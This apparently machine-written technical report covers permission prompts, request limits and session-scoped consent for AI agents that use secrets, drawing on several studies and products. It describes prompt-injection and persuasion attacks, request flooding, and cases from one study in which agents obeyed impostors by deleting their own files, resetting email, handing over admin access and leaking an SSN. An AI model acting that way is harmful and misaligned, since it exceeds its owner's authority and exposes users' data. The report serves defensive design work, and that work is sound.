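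In a 2024 draft of its identity standard, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped accepting a method in which users were supposed to compare two codes before approving, because people approved without comparing them. Carpenter (2024) quotes the draft in a public comment. The draft cites attackers who send many requests until the user accepts one to end the annoyance.

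Much of this applies to agents. A compromised agent can also send request after request, and its user may give in out of annoyance or confusion. CISA's advice to investigate refused requests is particularly relevant. A refused login can mean that someone has the password, since the notification goes out only after the password has worked. If a developer refuses an upload they never asked for, the agent may have read a prompt injection, and the sensible next step is to find out what it read, because continuing the session would leave the cause in place.

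Number matching is poorly suited to agent permission prompts. It works for logins because the number appears on the login screen, which the user can't see when an attacker is the one logging in. A developer using an agent did start the session, and harmful requests come from the same agent, in the same window, as legitimate ones, so the number would be just as easy to copy for a harmful upload. Designers could instead ask the approver to type a detail of the action, such as the name of the registry. That would prevent a reflexive yes and direct attention to the destination, but it would also slow down every legitimate request, and people might learn to copy the name without thinking.

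An unexpected request also stands out less in an agent's permission prompts than in login prompts. Someone who isn't logging in can simply refuse every login prompt, but an agent's user expects prompts and has to approve most of them to get any work done.

Number matching stops accidental approvals but does little against persuasion, even in logins, where it was first used. CISA rates it as resistant to repeated prompts but still vulnerable to phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into handing over what the login requires.

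### Limits on the number of requests

Agent toolkits mostly lack basic protection against repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and products and could test seven of them for flooding, meaning many approval requests within one run. None of the seven limited the rate of requests or the number waiting for an answer. In the five with a built-in pause for approval, the agent's model could make 20 requests in a single turn. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which they tested separately, allowed 50 pending requests and leaves rate limits to the software that uses it.

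They then tested a flood of requests against the simulated approver that reads only prominent fields. Without limits, the attack always succeeded. With limits, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even when the approver had a trusted display. These rates are imprecise because they ran 20 trials per setting, and the 95% interval for their default limits is 39% to 78%. The result also depends on the approver's assumed error rates.

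Kodathala and colleagues' gateway combines several limits:

- A rate limit allows six tool calls a minute in each session. This gives the approver more time to think and to notice that something is wrong, but a patient attacker can simply take longer.
- A cap on pending requests allows one at a time per session and three per user across all sessions. The approver never faces a long queue that they want to clear, although a new request can follow each answer.
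- The gateway merges identical requests into one. An agent can get around this by changing a detail, such as a file name or an amount.
- After three refusals, the gateway locks the agent out. This is the only one of these limits that fixes how many times an attacker can fail.

Under this formula, a lockout still leaves a substantial risk. If the third refusal ends the attack, the attacker gets three attempts. An approver who accepts one bad request in five will accept at least one of the three 49% of the time, which is within the range that Kodathala and colleagues measured. To get below 5%, the approver would have to accept fewer than 1.7% of bad requests. People in the experiments described so far did far worse. Limits reduce k, but a low risk also requires a low q, which depends on what the prompt shows and how closely the approver reads it.

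A strict lockout can block legitimate work. An uncompromised agent may be refused three times because the developer wants the work done differently, and an attacker could trigger a lockout on purpose to stop the agent from working. Logins have the same problem. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) generally requires services to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures. It also suggests increasing waits after failed attempts, from 30 seconds up to an hour, to make it less likely that an attacker locks out the rightful user.

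The limit of 100 would be far too high for approval prompts. NIST chose it with guessing in mind, and 100 guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But an approver who wrongly accepts one request in ten is almost certain to accept at least one if sent 100.

The effect of a lockout also depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated approver stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and the decision passes to the person. The developer then learns that something may be wrong, but an attacker whose requests the model keeps refusing also gets a way to reach a human approver, who may be easier to persuade. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process instead. For actions that use a secret, it would be safer to end the session, or at least to show the person the refused requests before any new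 one.

The lockout counts refusals, so it never triggers if a developer approves 50 harmless requests and then one harmful upload. The harmful request also comes at the point in the session where Anthropic's testers refused only about one in 20.

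## Requests that look right in their context

An approver can read an accurate prompt carefully and still approve something harmful. Suppose the developer in the release example gets a message, apparently from a fellow maintainer, about a serious bug that needs a new release within the hour. The agent reads the same message, prepares the release and asks for permission to upload it. The prompt correctly shows the package, the registry and the deployment token. But if an attacker wrote the message and slipped a change into the code, the developer publishes the attacker's version by approving the upload.

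The context misleads the developer even though nothing in that prompt is false. The task is plausible, the sender seems familiar, the deadline discourages checking, and the agent's earlier steps all led up to an upload. A trusted display can't correct this because it shows the action, not whether the reason for it is genuine.

### What makes people grant or refuse a request

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and based a survey on the findings. Of the 115 practitioners who took the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

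| Feature of the request | Stated response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent runs in a controlled environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trusted tool or vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deletes files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
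| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

About two thirds of respondents are less willing to grant a request that doesn't fit the task, but the survey doesn't show how much less.

Whether a request fits the task is a useful cue because it is easy to check. Developers know what they asked for, even if they can't interpret the command, and they don't have to believe the agent to make the comparison. The cue also catches many crude attacks. For example, an agent that asks for a deployment token while correcting spelling mistakes has probably gone wrong. People act on this cue to some extent. In the study of 34 people supervising a simulated agent, participants approved nearly all the actions the task required but fewer than half of those that went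 beyond it.

Attackers also benefit when a request fits the developer's current task. During a release, the developer expects a request to use the deployment token, so an attacker who wants the token used has an incentive to wait for a release or invent a reason for one. Checking whether a request fits the task filters out attacks that ignore the task, but not those that resemble it.

Approvers also tend to judge whether a request fits by the kind of action, but the harm may be in a detail. An upload is expected during a release, for example, but the uploaded code may have been altered. Some practitioners look at only part of a request, with 31.8% saying they check the named file and 25.2% saying they focus on the command or title. Neither check would reveal a change that the agent made to the package several steps earlier.

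One interviewee responds to deletion requests by asking the agent for a reason. That reason has the same weakness as one given in the permission prompt, so the developer would do better to check the project's own records.

### Why stated refusals may not predict behaviour

The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media. They chose from fixed answers and had no task to finish. Their answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

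A rule such as "never grant access to sensitive data" also works only if the approver recognises that the request involves sensitive data. The survey labelled the data as sensitive, but a real prompt may not. As in the release example, an upload command can use a deployment token without displaying it, so a developer who believes in the rule could break it without noticing.

The rule is also harder to follow at work than in a survey, because refusing the token during a release prevents the release. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and did not intend to read any of what the agent produced.

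Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people will notice a problem. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, yet most noticed nothing wrong. The practitioners' stated limits are still good evidence of what people want a permission system to prevent, and designers could enforce some of them in software instead of relying on the person to remember them.

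### How a persuaded agent passes persuasion on

An attacker can persuade an agent, directly or through another agent, to make the request to its own user, so the attacker doesn't have to write to the approver.

Boots (2026) tested how agents respond to this kind of influence in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*. A coordinator agent agreed only to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource, with citations, and to get a separate review. Other agents helped it prepare the brief. An adversarial agent then proposed releasing the brief externally, which the user had not authorized.

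Boots ran 60 matched pairs of cases. In one version, the adversary asked the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits. In the other, it appealed to the earlier agreement to support the release. The coordinator requested the unauthorized release in 26 of 60 cases without the appeal and in 58 of 60 with it. The appeal changed the outcome in 32 pairs, always towards an unauthorized request. The briefs were correct in every case, so checking the quality of the agent's work would not have revealed the problem.

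Every recipient in this experiment was a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and a gateway blocked every unauthorized request before it could run. The result therefore doesn't show how often a person would give in to a similar appeal or approve the persuaded agent's request.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The version without the appeal explicitly invited the coordinator to judge the proposal on its merits, which may have encouraged restraint. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have changed the force of the request as well as invoking consistency. In another condition, which had no earlier agreement, the coordinator made the unauthorized request in all 60 cases. The limited agreement may therefore have restrained the coordinator until the adversary reinterpreted it, although the two conditions differed in other ways.

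Claims of authority made no measurable difference, but they could still be harmful. Without approval from the user, the coordinator requested the release in all 60 cases whether or not the adversary claimed a special role, so the rate could not have gone any higher.

In a product with permission prompts, requests like these could reach a person instead of a gateway. The person would see a request from their own agent, attached to otherwise good work, and might never see the message that prompted it. Li and colleagues argue that this matters because people are suspicious of unsolicited messages but inclined to trust an agent they have given a task. They think the user's main question shifts from whether something is safe to whether it is done.

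In Boots's experiment, the rate of violations under attack rose from 47.5% to 76.25% when agents could see the origin of each claim. It fell to 15.0% when trusted software instead checked the evidence and the instructions told agents to check what the user had permitted, and the agents still completed all 80 legitimate tasks. This is a reason to show the user's original authorization next to the request in a permission prompt, though again the evidence comes from models.

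An agent persuaded by a false story can also spread it directly to people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. In a follow-up test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, described an invented emergency and told the agent to warn as many people as possible. The agent emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. The test did not involve a permission prompt, but it shows how an impostor's claim can reach people through an agent they already know.

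### Who is asking, and who may answer

The same researchers found that an agent could recognise an impostor in one conversation and accept them in the next. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent checked the permanent user ID and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion. It obeyed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and to hand over administrative access.

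A fresh session removes old permissions, but it may also remove the record of a request that somebody refused for good reason. The software should keep that record even if the agent doesn't.

In another case, a researcher who didn't own the agent told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, asked for confirmation, and went ahead once the researcher agreed. The agent lost access to its email, but the message remained in the provider's mailbox. The agent had sought approval from the person who wanted the action, when the owner, who would bear the consequences, was the one entitled to give it.

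In a third case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the email said was compromised. An attacker in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer.

A human approver can make the same mistake. A developer who doubts the urgent message about the release might reply to it or ask the agent whether the sender is genuine, but neither proves anything. The developer has to reach the other maintainer by a route that doesn't depend on the message, such as a phone number they already had.

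An agent can misjudge a request as well as the identity of the person making it. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed the number when asked for the full email that contained it. Its refusal depended on how the researcher described the data, much as a person with a rule about sensitive data has to recognise the data to apply the rule.

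In all of these cases, the attackers deceived AI agents, not human approvers. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded.

Software can verify who answered a prompt more reliably than a display name can. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's own device, so a stranger in the chat can't approve anything. In their experiments, using a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's machine, though the phone would matter if the attacker controlled that machine. Both methods verify that the right person approved the release, but not the identity of the person who asked for it.

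Consent phishing exploits this gap in ordinary online accounts. The attacker persuades someone to authorize a real application under a false pretext. The consent screen can be genuine and list the requested access accurately. The attacker doesn't need the password because the approval gives the application access. The target can at least ask why an unfamiliar application is requesting access. In the release example, the developer installed the agent and started the session, and expects it to ask for the token, so the request is less suspicious.

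### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Earlier steps can make a later one seem routine. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher began with a legitimate conversation about research, then asked two agents to list files, and then asked them to move a file. One agent refused. The other complied with everything and later wrote that it had become comfortable with "just this small thing" without noticing the pattern.

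Steps that are each acceptable can also be harmful in combination. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an external auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file earlier.

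Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is visible in the request itself, as when the agent tries to send the report to someone the user has ruled out. A package release can be a cumulative violation if a build step includes a file containing the deployment token. The later upload goes to the right registry under the right name, but it publishes the token along with the code.

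Their proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of what the agent does and which files it uses. When the agent writes a new file, the ledger gives that file the history of everything that went into it. If L(z) is the recorded history of a file z, and the agent makes a new file z′ from z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's history therefore includes the histories of all its sources. This is deliberately cautious, because a file can be derived from sensitive data without containing any. A legitimate report of invoice totals also comes from the raw rows, so the software has to account for how the agent produced the file as well as where its data came from.

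Before a consequential action, the software compares the action's likely effect with the user's original restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. The approver sees the restriction in the user's own words, the exact action, and one sentence that combines the action with the relevant history. In the invoice example, the approver reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction, and they can open the records behind it.

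### Whether showing consequences helps

If missing context causes the mistake, an obvious response is to put the consequences in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of malicious requests. The rate was 32.5% among those who saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% among those who saw the ledger.

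The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the benefit of organising those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, the approval rate for malicious requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may have been no better. Most of the improvement came from showing people the additional information.

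The ledger did no better when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. This is a weak result on the problem the design addresses, although 30 decisions are too few to be conclusive. A one-sentence summary may compress a long chain too much for the reader to follow.

The extra information also slowed decisions. The median decision time was 33.2 seconds with the ledger, 38.6 with the log and 16.3 with the short description. For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, the ledger would add about 28 minutes compared with the short description. Participants also found the ledger more demanding than the short description and approved fewer of the legitimate requests with it (85.8% versus 91.7%). Malicious requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in the study, and approval fatigue could erode the benefit there.

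The participants also saw correct summaries. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, including 95.0% of the local ones and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. It detected 63.8% of the cumulative violations when parts of the record were missing. When the software misses a violation, an approver who relies on the summary could be more confident that nothing is wrong than one who had to read the log.

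Some of these decisions don't need a person. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block violations and unknown cases automatically, one agent carried out unauthorized actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the record was incomplete, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished.

Running a command is a more direct way to find out what it does. Caper, a system presented in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), saves a copy of the working environment and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It then gives an automated approver a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. Caper keeps the result if the approver allows the command; otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

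Wu and colleagues tested the system on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so no one could distinguish the two from the command alone. The approver was always a language model, so the experiment shows what information about consequences can reveal, but not whether people would use it.

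| What the automated approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects reduced harm at least as much as running the command and observing them. Running it helped mainly because the approver stopped rejecting safe work. This matters because false alarms give people a reason to turn a safeguard off.

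Dangerous tasks ended in harm more often when the approver saw the conversation along with the command and its observed effects (7.8%) than when it saw only the command and effects (1.0%). The difference is about seven tasks, and each task ran once. The conversation may have made some harmful effects look like part of the job, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The benefit also depended on the approver. With a weaker model, the report of observed effects cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Accurate information seems to have made that model more willing to approve in general. A person could respond the same way to a detailed report they only half understand.

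On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 19.7% without approval and at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. With Caper, the agent completed 48.6% of the tasks safely, down from 57.4% without approval, partly because it declined or paused more often. Running commands in the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The approver's decision took about three seconds with or without the report.

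Caper can restore files, but it can't recall anything that has left the sandbox, so the network stays off during the trial run. This seriously limits trial runs of actions that use a secret, because their main effects usually occur at a remote service. An attacker could also write code that detects the sandbox, delays the harm, or spreads it across several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks.

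In the release example, Caper could report that a process read the deployment token and tried to contact the registry. It might also show that a build step had changed the package. It could not verify that the maintainer who asked for the urgent release was real, so the developer would still have to check before approving the upload.

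## How session-scoped consent works

In the release example, session-scoped consent would let the developer approve uploads once instead of one at a time. How much authority this gives the agent depends on how precisely the grant describes the permitted uploads.

### What a session grant specifies

A well-defined session grant specifies five things:

- the secret, such as the deployment token
- the permitted use, such as uploading one package to one registry
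- the agent session that may use the secret
- the end condition, meaning the event or time that ends the grant
- the number of uses allowed

Software can check every attempted use against these. Suppose a grant gives session a up to n uses of secret s for a set of actions U, until time T. An attempt by session a′ to use secret s′ for action x at time t is covered only if

s′ = s, x ∈ U, a′ = a, t < T and k < n,

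where k is the number of uses so far. If any condition fails, the agent needs a new approval. Nobody knows in advance when an agent will finish, so T is usually the earliest of several events:

T = min(T_finish, T_close, T_max).

Here the agent finishes at T_finish, the user closes the session at T_close, and T_max is a fixed limit in case neither happens.

The grant in SUDP, the protocol proposed by Yu and colleagues, has fields for most of this, including the expiry and the "multiplicity", which is the number of uses allowed, from one to unlimited. Yu and colleagues suggest a single use for high-authority transactions and unlimited uses for low-risk repeated actions, such as reading an inbox. The approver chooses the scope, time window and number of uses. The protocol's guarantees hold for any choice, so asking about every use is optional and is the narrowest setting.

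SUDP has no separate field for the agent session. A designer could include a session identifier in the operation's constraints and set the expiry to the longest session they want to allow. The software would also have to cancel the grant if the session ended before then.

The release example could use any of the three types of consent. Yu and colleagues don't give this example or sort grants into these types, so the mapping to SUDP's fields is an illustration and not part of their protocol.

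| Part of the grant | Per-use | Session-scoped | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Deployment token | Deployment token | Deployment token |
| Permitted use | Upload this exact package file to the public registry | Upload any version of this package to the public registry | Upload any version of this package to the public registry |
| Agent session | This one | This one | Any |
| Expiry | Ten minutes | Eight hours, or earlier if the session ends | Six months |
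| Multiplicity | 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Yu and colleagues call any grant with unlimited uses a "standing grant", even if it expires within an hour. In this report, an unlimited grant that ends with the session counts as session-scoped.

What a grant permits matters as much as how many times it can be used. A grant for one exact file only lets the agent publish that file again, while a grant for any version lets each later upload contain different code. A session grant usually needs the broader description because the later versions don't exist yet when the developer approves the grant.

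SUDP also allows a batch grant, in which the approver reviews an ordered list of operations and authorises them all with one signature. For a package that goes to three registries, this would replace three prompts with one and still show the developer every upload. A batch grant works only if the agent can list all the operations in advance.

### 1Password for Claude, step by step

The password manager company 1Password has built session-scoped consent into 1Password for Claude, which lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing the user's passwords. In the release example, the product would apply if Claude signed in to the registry's website, but not if Claude uploaded the package from a shell with a token.

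The user first pairs the Claude desktop app with 1Password. When the app asks to connect, 1Password checks that the app has a valid signature, was published by Anthropic and is on a list of approved partner apps. The user then confirms the pairing for a particular 1Password account. 1Password saves the pairing, which gives the app standing permission to request logins but doesn't release any.

Each time Claude starts an agent session, the app gives 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Every request must include proof that it comes from a holder of the session's keys. One session can't see the logins that the user approved for another.

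When Claude needs to sign in somewhere, it describes what it is trying to do and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as untrusted. It uses them only to search for matching logins and displays them as plain text, so a request can't imitate 1Password's interface or release a login by itself. A false reason could still persuade the user to approve the request.

The 1Password desktop app then shows a prompt with the matching logins already selected. The user can swap them, add others or refuse. Preselection saves time, but it lets the agent's description influence which logins are selected by default. Someone with a personal account and an administrator account on the same site could release the wrong login by accepting the default.

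If the user approves, the desktop app sends the selected logins to the 1Password browser extension over an encrypted channel. The extension keeps them in memory, encrypted with keys derived from the session's secrets, and never writes them to disk. Claude can see the title, username and saved websites of each approved login, but not the password.

The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. This check helps even if an attacker has persuaded the user to approve a login, because approval doesn't make the extension enter the password on a lookalike site.

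Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, the extension clears the form before Claude resumes. The extension also hides its usual suggestions and notifications in any tab that Claude controls, so Claude can't click them to reach a login that the user hasn't approved.

The extension deletes the stored logins when Claude signals that its task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The nine-hour limit matters because a compromised agent could keep its task open, and many people leave their browser running all day.

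1Password lists four risks that it accepts:

- An attacker who has administrator access to the Mac, or can run code as the user, can interfere with these protections.
- After pairing, 1Password relies on the Claude app to represent its sessions accurately. A compromised app could request logins, although the user would still have to approve each release.
- Once the extension submits a login, the website has it, and so does any script running on the page.
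- After Claude signs in, only Claude's own safeguards govern what it does on the website.

Of these, the reliance on the Claude app matters most for session-scoped consent. 1Password can verify that a request comes from a holder of the session's keys, but not that the session corresponds to a single task. If the app ran two tasks under one identifier, the second task might be able to use a login the user had approved for the first. The approval requirement wouldn't prevent this, because the user would already have released the login to that session.

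### Two meanings of session consent

According to 1Password's documentation, "a new agent session means a new prompt". This rule determines when approval ends, but not how often Claude can use a login before then. Because the extension can store approved logins for hours, one approval probably covers repeated sign-ins with the same login. A request for a different login needs a new prompt.

"Session consent" can mean that approvals expire when the session ends, so a new session requires a new prompt. It can also mean that one approval covers later uses within the session without further prompts. A system may do either or both.

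| | Approval ends with the session | Approval carries over to later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Every use needs a prompt | Per-use consent | Not possible, because no authority remains after each use |
| One approval covers later uses | Session-scoped consent | Standing grant |

The distinction matters because it changes how many prompts the developer sees. If a developer runs S sessions and the agent uses the token m times in each, per-use consent takes S × m prompts, session-scoped consent takes S, and a standing grant takes one. For 20 sessions with five uploads each, the totals are 100, 20 and 1.

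A developer who switches from per-use to session-scoped consent therefore answers 80 fewer prompts, but four of the five uploads in each session happen without a separate decision. Switching from a standing grant adds 19 prompts, but each approval ends with its session. Session-scoped consent can be stricter or looser than what it replaces, so anyone who claims it improves security should say what they are comparing it with.

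Some products limit a longer approval to one agent instead of one session. The 1Password integration in OpenClaw lets the user allow a single tool call or choose "allow always", which creates a standing grant for one agent and one secret. Other agents need their own approval, but the grant doesn't end with the session.

OpenClaw also returns the secret's value to the agent when a request succeeds, so "Allow once" limits the agent to one retrieval but not to one use. Software can enforce a limit on uses only if it keeps the secret from the agent.

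### "Allow for this session" in coding agents

Coding agents usually offer session approval for a tool or a type of action rather than for a particular secret, so the approval also covers any secret the tool can reach.

According to GitHub, approving a tool for the session in Copilot CLI lets the agent run it with any options. A developer who approves an upload tool so that the agent can publish to a test registry may also be allowing uploads to the public one, because the destination is often set by an option. GitHub also warns that if the user approves the command for deleting files for the session, Copilot can delete anything in the current directory or its subdirectories without asking.

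The same answer automatically approves any parallel requests of the same type that are already waiting. A developer who has read one request carefully may therefore approve several others they haven't read.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the session option in Codex as covering "that type of action". An unofficial guide hosted by Mintlify describes it more narrowly, as covering identical operations until Codex restarts. Under the narrower description, approval to upload one version of a package might not cover the next version, while under the broader one it could cover every upload in the session.

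According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets configured for an environment available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. A setup script could use a secret to download private dependencies, but the agent couldn't use it to publish a release. This protects the secret without relying on an approver, but it works only for tasks in which the agent doesn't need the secret.

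According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, the saved rule also applies in worktrees, which are additional working copies of the same repository. For a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

Some Claude Code prompts also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing this option approves the current action and lets an automated approver review later ones, so a single answer can change who decides for the rest of the session.

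The standard prompts in Copilot CLI and Claude Code let the developer give an approval that lasts beyond the current request, but they have no matching "no for this session". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code users can do something similar with a deny rule, but they have to write it outside the prompt. A session-long refusal would let the developer rule out uploads for the rest of the run, so the agent couldn't get approval later by changing the details of its request.

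### Agent Secret: approving a command and its secrets

Kovyrin (2026), in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, describes a limitation of approving access to a whole password vault. 1Password's command-line tool can require a fingerprint before it releases secrets, which works well when someone has just run a command and expects the prompt. When several agents run in parallel, the person may not know which agent made the request, which secrets it needs, why it needs them or which command will receive them. Approval also gives short-term access to the vault, which could expose unrelated secrets.

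Kovyrin built Agent Secret, an approval broker for macOS, to make these requests more specific. The agent submits a command, the secrets it needs, and a reason. The prompt shows these along with the working directory and the account that holds the secrets. If the user approves, Agent Secret passes the secrets to that command's process without returning them to the agent.

Agent Secret can also reuse an approval without a new prompt. According to Agent Secret's website, a reusable approval covers only the same command, directory, secrets and account, and has a time limit and a maximum number of uses. The software holds the secrets' values in memory and clears them when the approval expires.

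The reusable approvals in Kovyrin's *Agent Secret* resemble session-scoped consent but aren't tied to an agent session. *Agent Secret* lists session handles as out of scope, and the software supports single commands, not long-lived shell sessions. A time limit and a use count are easier to enforce than the end of a session because the software doesn't have to decide when the agent has finished. But the listed limits don't include the agent's identity, so a second agent running the same command in the same directory might be able to reuse the first agent's approval.

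| Approval | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI, session option | One tool, with any options | When the running session ends |
| Codex, session option | One type of action | When the session ends |
| Claude Code, file edits | Edits to files | When the session ends |
| 1Password for Claude | Selected logins, on matching websites | When the task ends, the browser closes or nine hours pass |
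| Agent Secret, reusable approval | One command in one directory, with named secrets | When the time limit or use count runs out |

Naming the command doesn't control what it does. Kovyrin says Agent Secret is not a sandbox, and that an approved process can use or leak the secrets it receives. In the release example, the upload program would receive the deployment token, and any build script it started might too. Approving a familiar upload program is therefore safer than approving a script that the agent can edit.

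Projects can store the list of secrets, the time limit and the reason in a profile, so the agent doesn't have to specify them each time. The stored reason may look more official because it is the same in every prompt. But agents can help write these profiles, so the reason is only as reliable as the person's review of the file.

Kovyrin's team has used Agent Secret daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. Kovyrin says a request is sometimes the first sign that an agent is about to do something unintended. This account from the tool's developer suggests the prompts are practical to use, but it doesn't show how often people approve harmful requests.

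### Where a session begins and ends

Session-scoped consent depends on a session being one bounded run, but in coding agents the word often means something that can continue indefinitely. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* defines a session as a saved conversation tied to a project directory. A developer can close it on Monday and resume it on Thursday.

Claude Code's permission mode determines which actions need a prompt. When a developer resumes a conversation, its mode depends on how they resume it. Continuing it directly from the terminal usually restores its previous mode. Selecting it from the list at launch usually gives it the mode of a new session, and switching to it from another conversation usually keeps the currently active mode.

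According to a summary on the website Agent Workspace, an analysis of Claude Code's design found that the tool deliberately never restores permissions when a session resumes. This is consistent with Anthropic's documentation if "permissions" means individual approvals, which Anthropic doesn't list among the things a resumed session restores. But Claude Code does restore the permission mode, which can matter more than any individual approval because it can determine whether the developer sees prompts at all. The exception is the mode that skips permission prompts, which Claude Code doesn't restore when the developer resumes from the terminal.

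Ending an approval also doesn't undo whatever influenced the agent. A resumed conversation can bring back the results of earlier tool calls, including any prompt injection they contained. The developer would see a new permission prompt, but it might come from an agent that is still following the attacker's instructions.

Background tasks make it harder to tell when a session has ended. Claude Code can keep a session running in the background with its current permission mode, and resuming a conversation restores scheduled tasks that haven't expired. Copilot CLI can repeat a prompt on a schedule, such as running tests every hour. If a scheduled task runs in a session where the developer has approved a tool, the task may use that approval when nobody is watching.

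The developer may also be away when a new request arrives. GitHub's *About remote control* describes how users can answer a running session's permission requests from a phone. Work can then continue, but the approver may see less of the project. For unattended work, a session should time out after a period without input from the developer. Agent activity should not reset the clock, because the session would then never time out while the agent kept working.

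Sub-agents raise the question of who receives the grant. Copilot's model can delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a separate process with its own role, if it judges that this would work better. The developer may not know the sub-agent exists. A sub-agent that inherits every approval and reads untrusted web pages could use a token the developer meant only for the release. If sub-agents inherit no approvals, the developer has to answer more prompts. In 1Password's design, inheritance would depend on whether the Claude app enrolled the sub-agent as a separate session.

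Parallel sessions cause a similar problem. In Claude Code, a developer can branch a conversation, which creates a copy with its own session identifier. But if they resume the same session in two terminals without branching, both write to one transcript, according to Anthropic. A grant tied only to the session identifier would apply to both agents. A separate key for each process would let the software tell them apart, and a prompt that named the process and its task would let the developer tell them apart too.

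## Whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions

With a session grant for the deployment token, the developer answers fewer prompts. That saves time, and it may also improve the decisions that remain. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People read prompts more carefully when prompts are rare.
2. A session grant makes prompts rare.
3. A prompt at a known moment, such as the start of a release, is easier to judge than one that interrupts other work.
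4. Therefore an unexpected request later in the session stands out, and the developer is more likely to refuse it.

### Whether people read rare prompts more carefully

The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with the first premise. But most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so making prompts rare can't be enough on its own.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers a more direct test. The 34 people answered a prompt for each of the simulated agent's 18 actions, and two other groups supervised the same actions with fewer prompts. In one, an automated approver allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person. In the other, people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting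 something and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Approval rate for prompts that went beyond the task | Share of all such actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An automated approver, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

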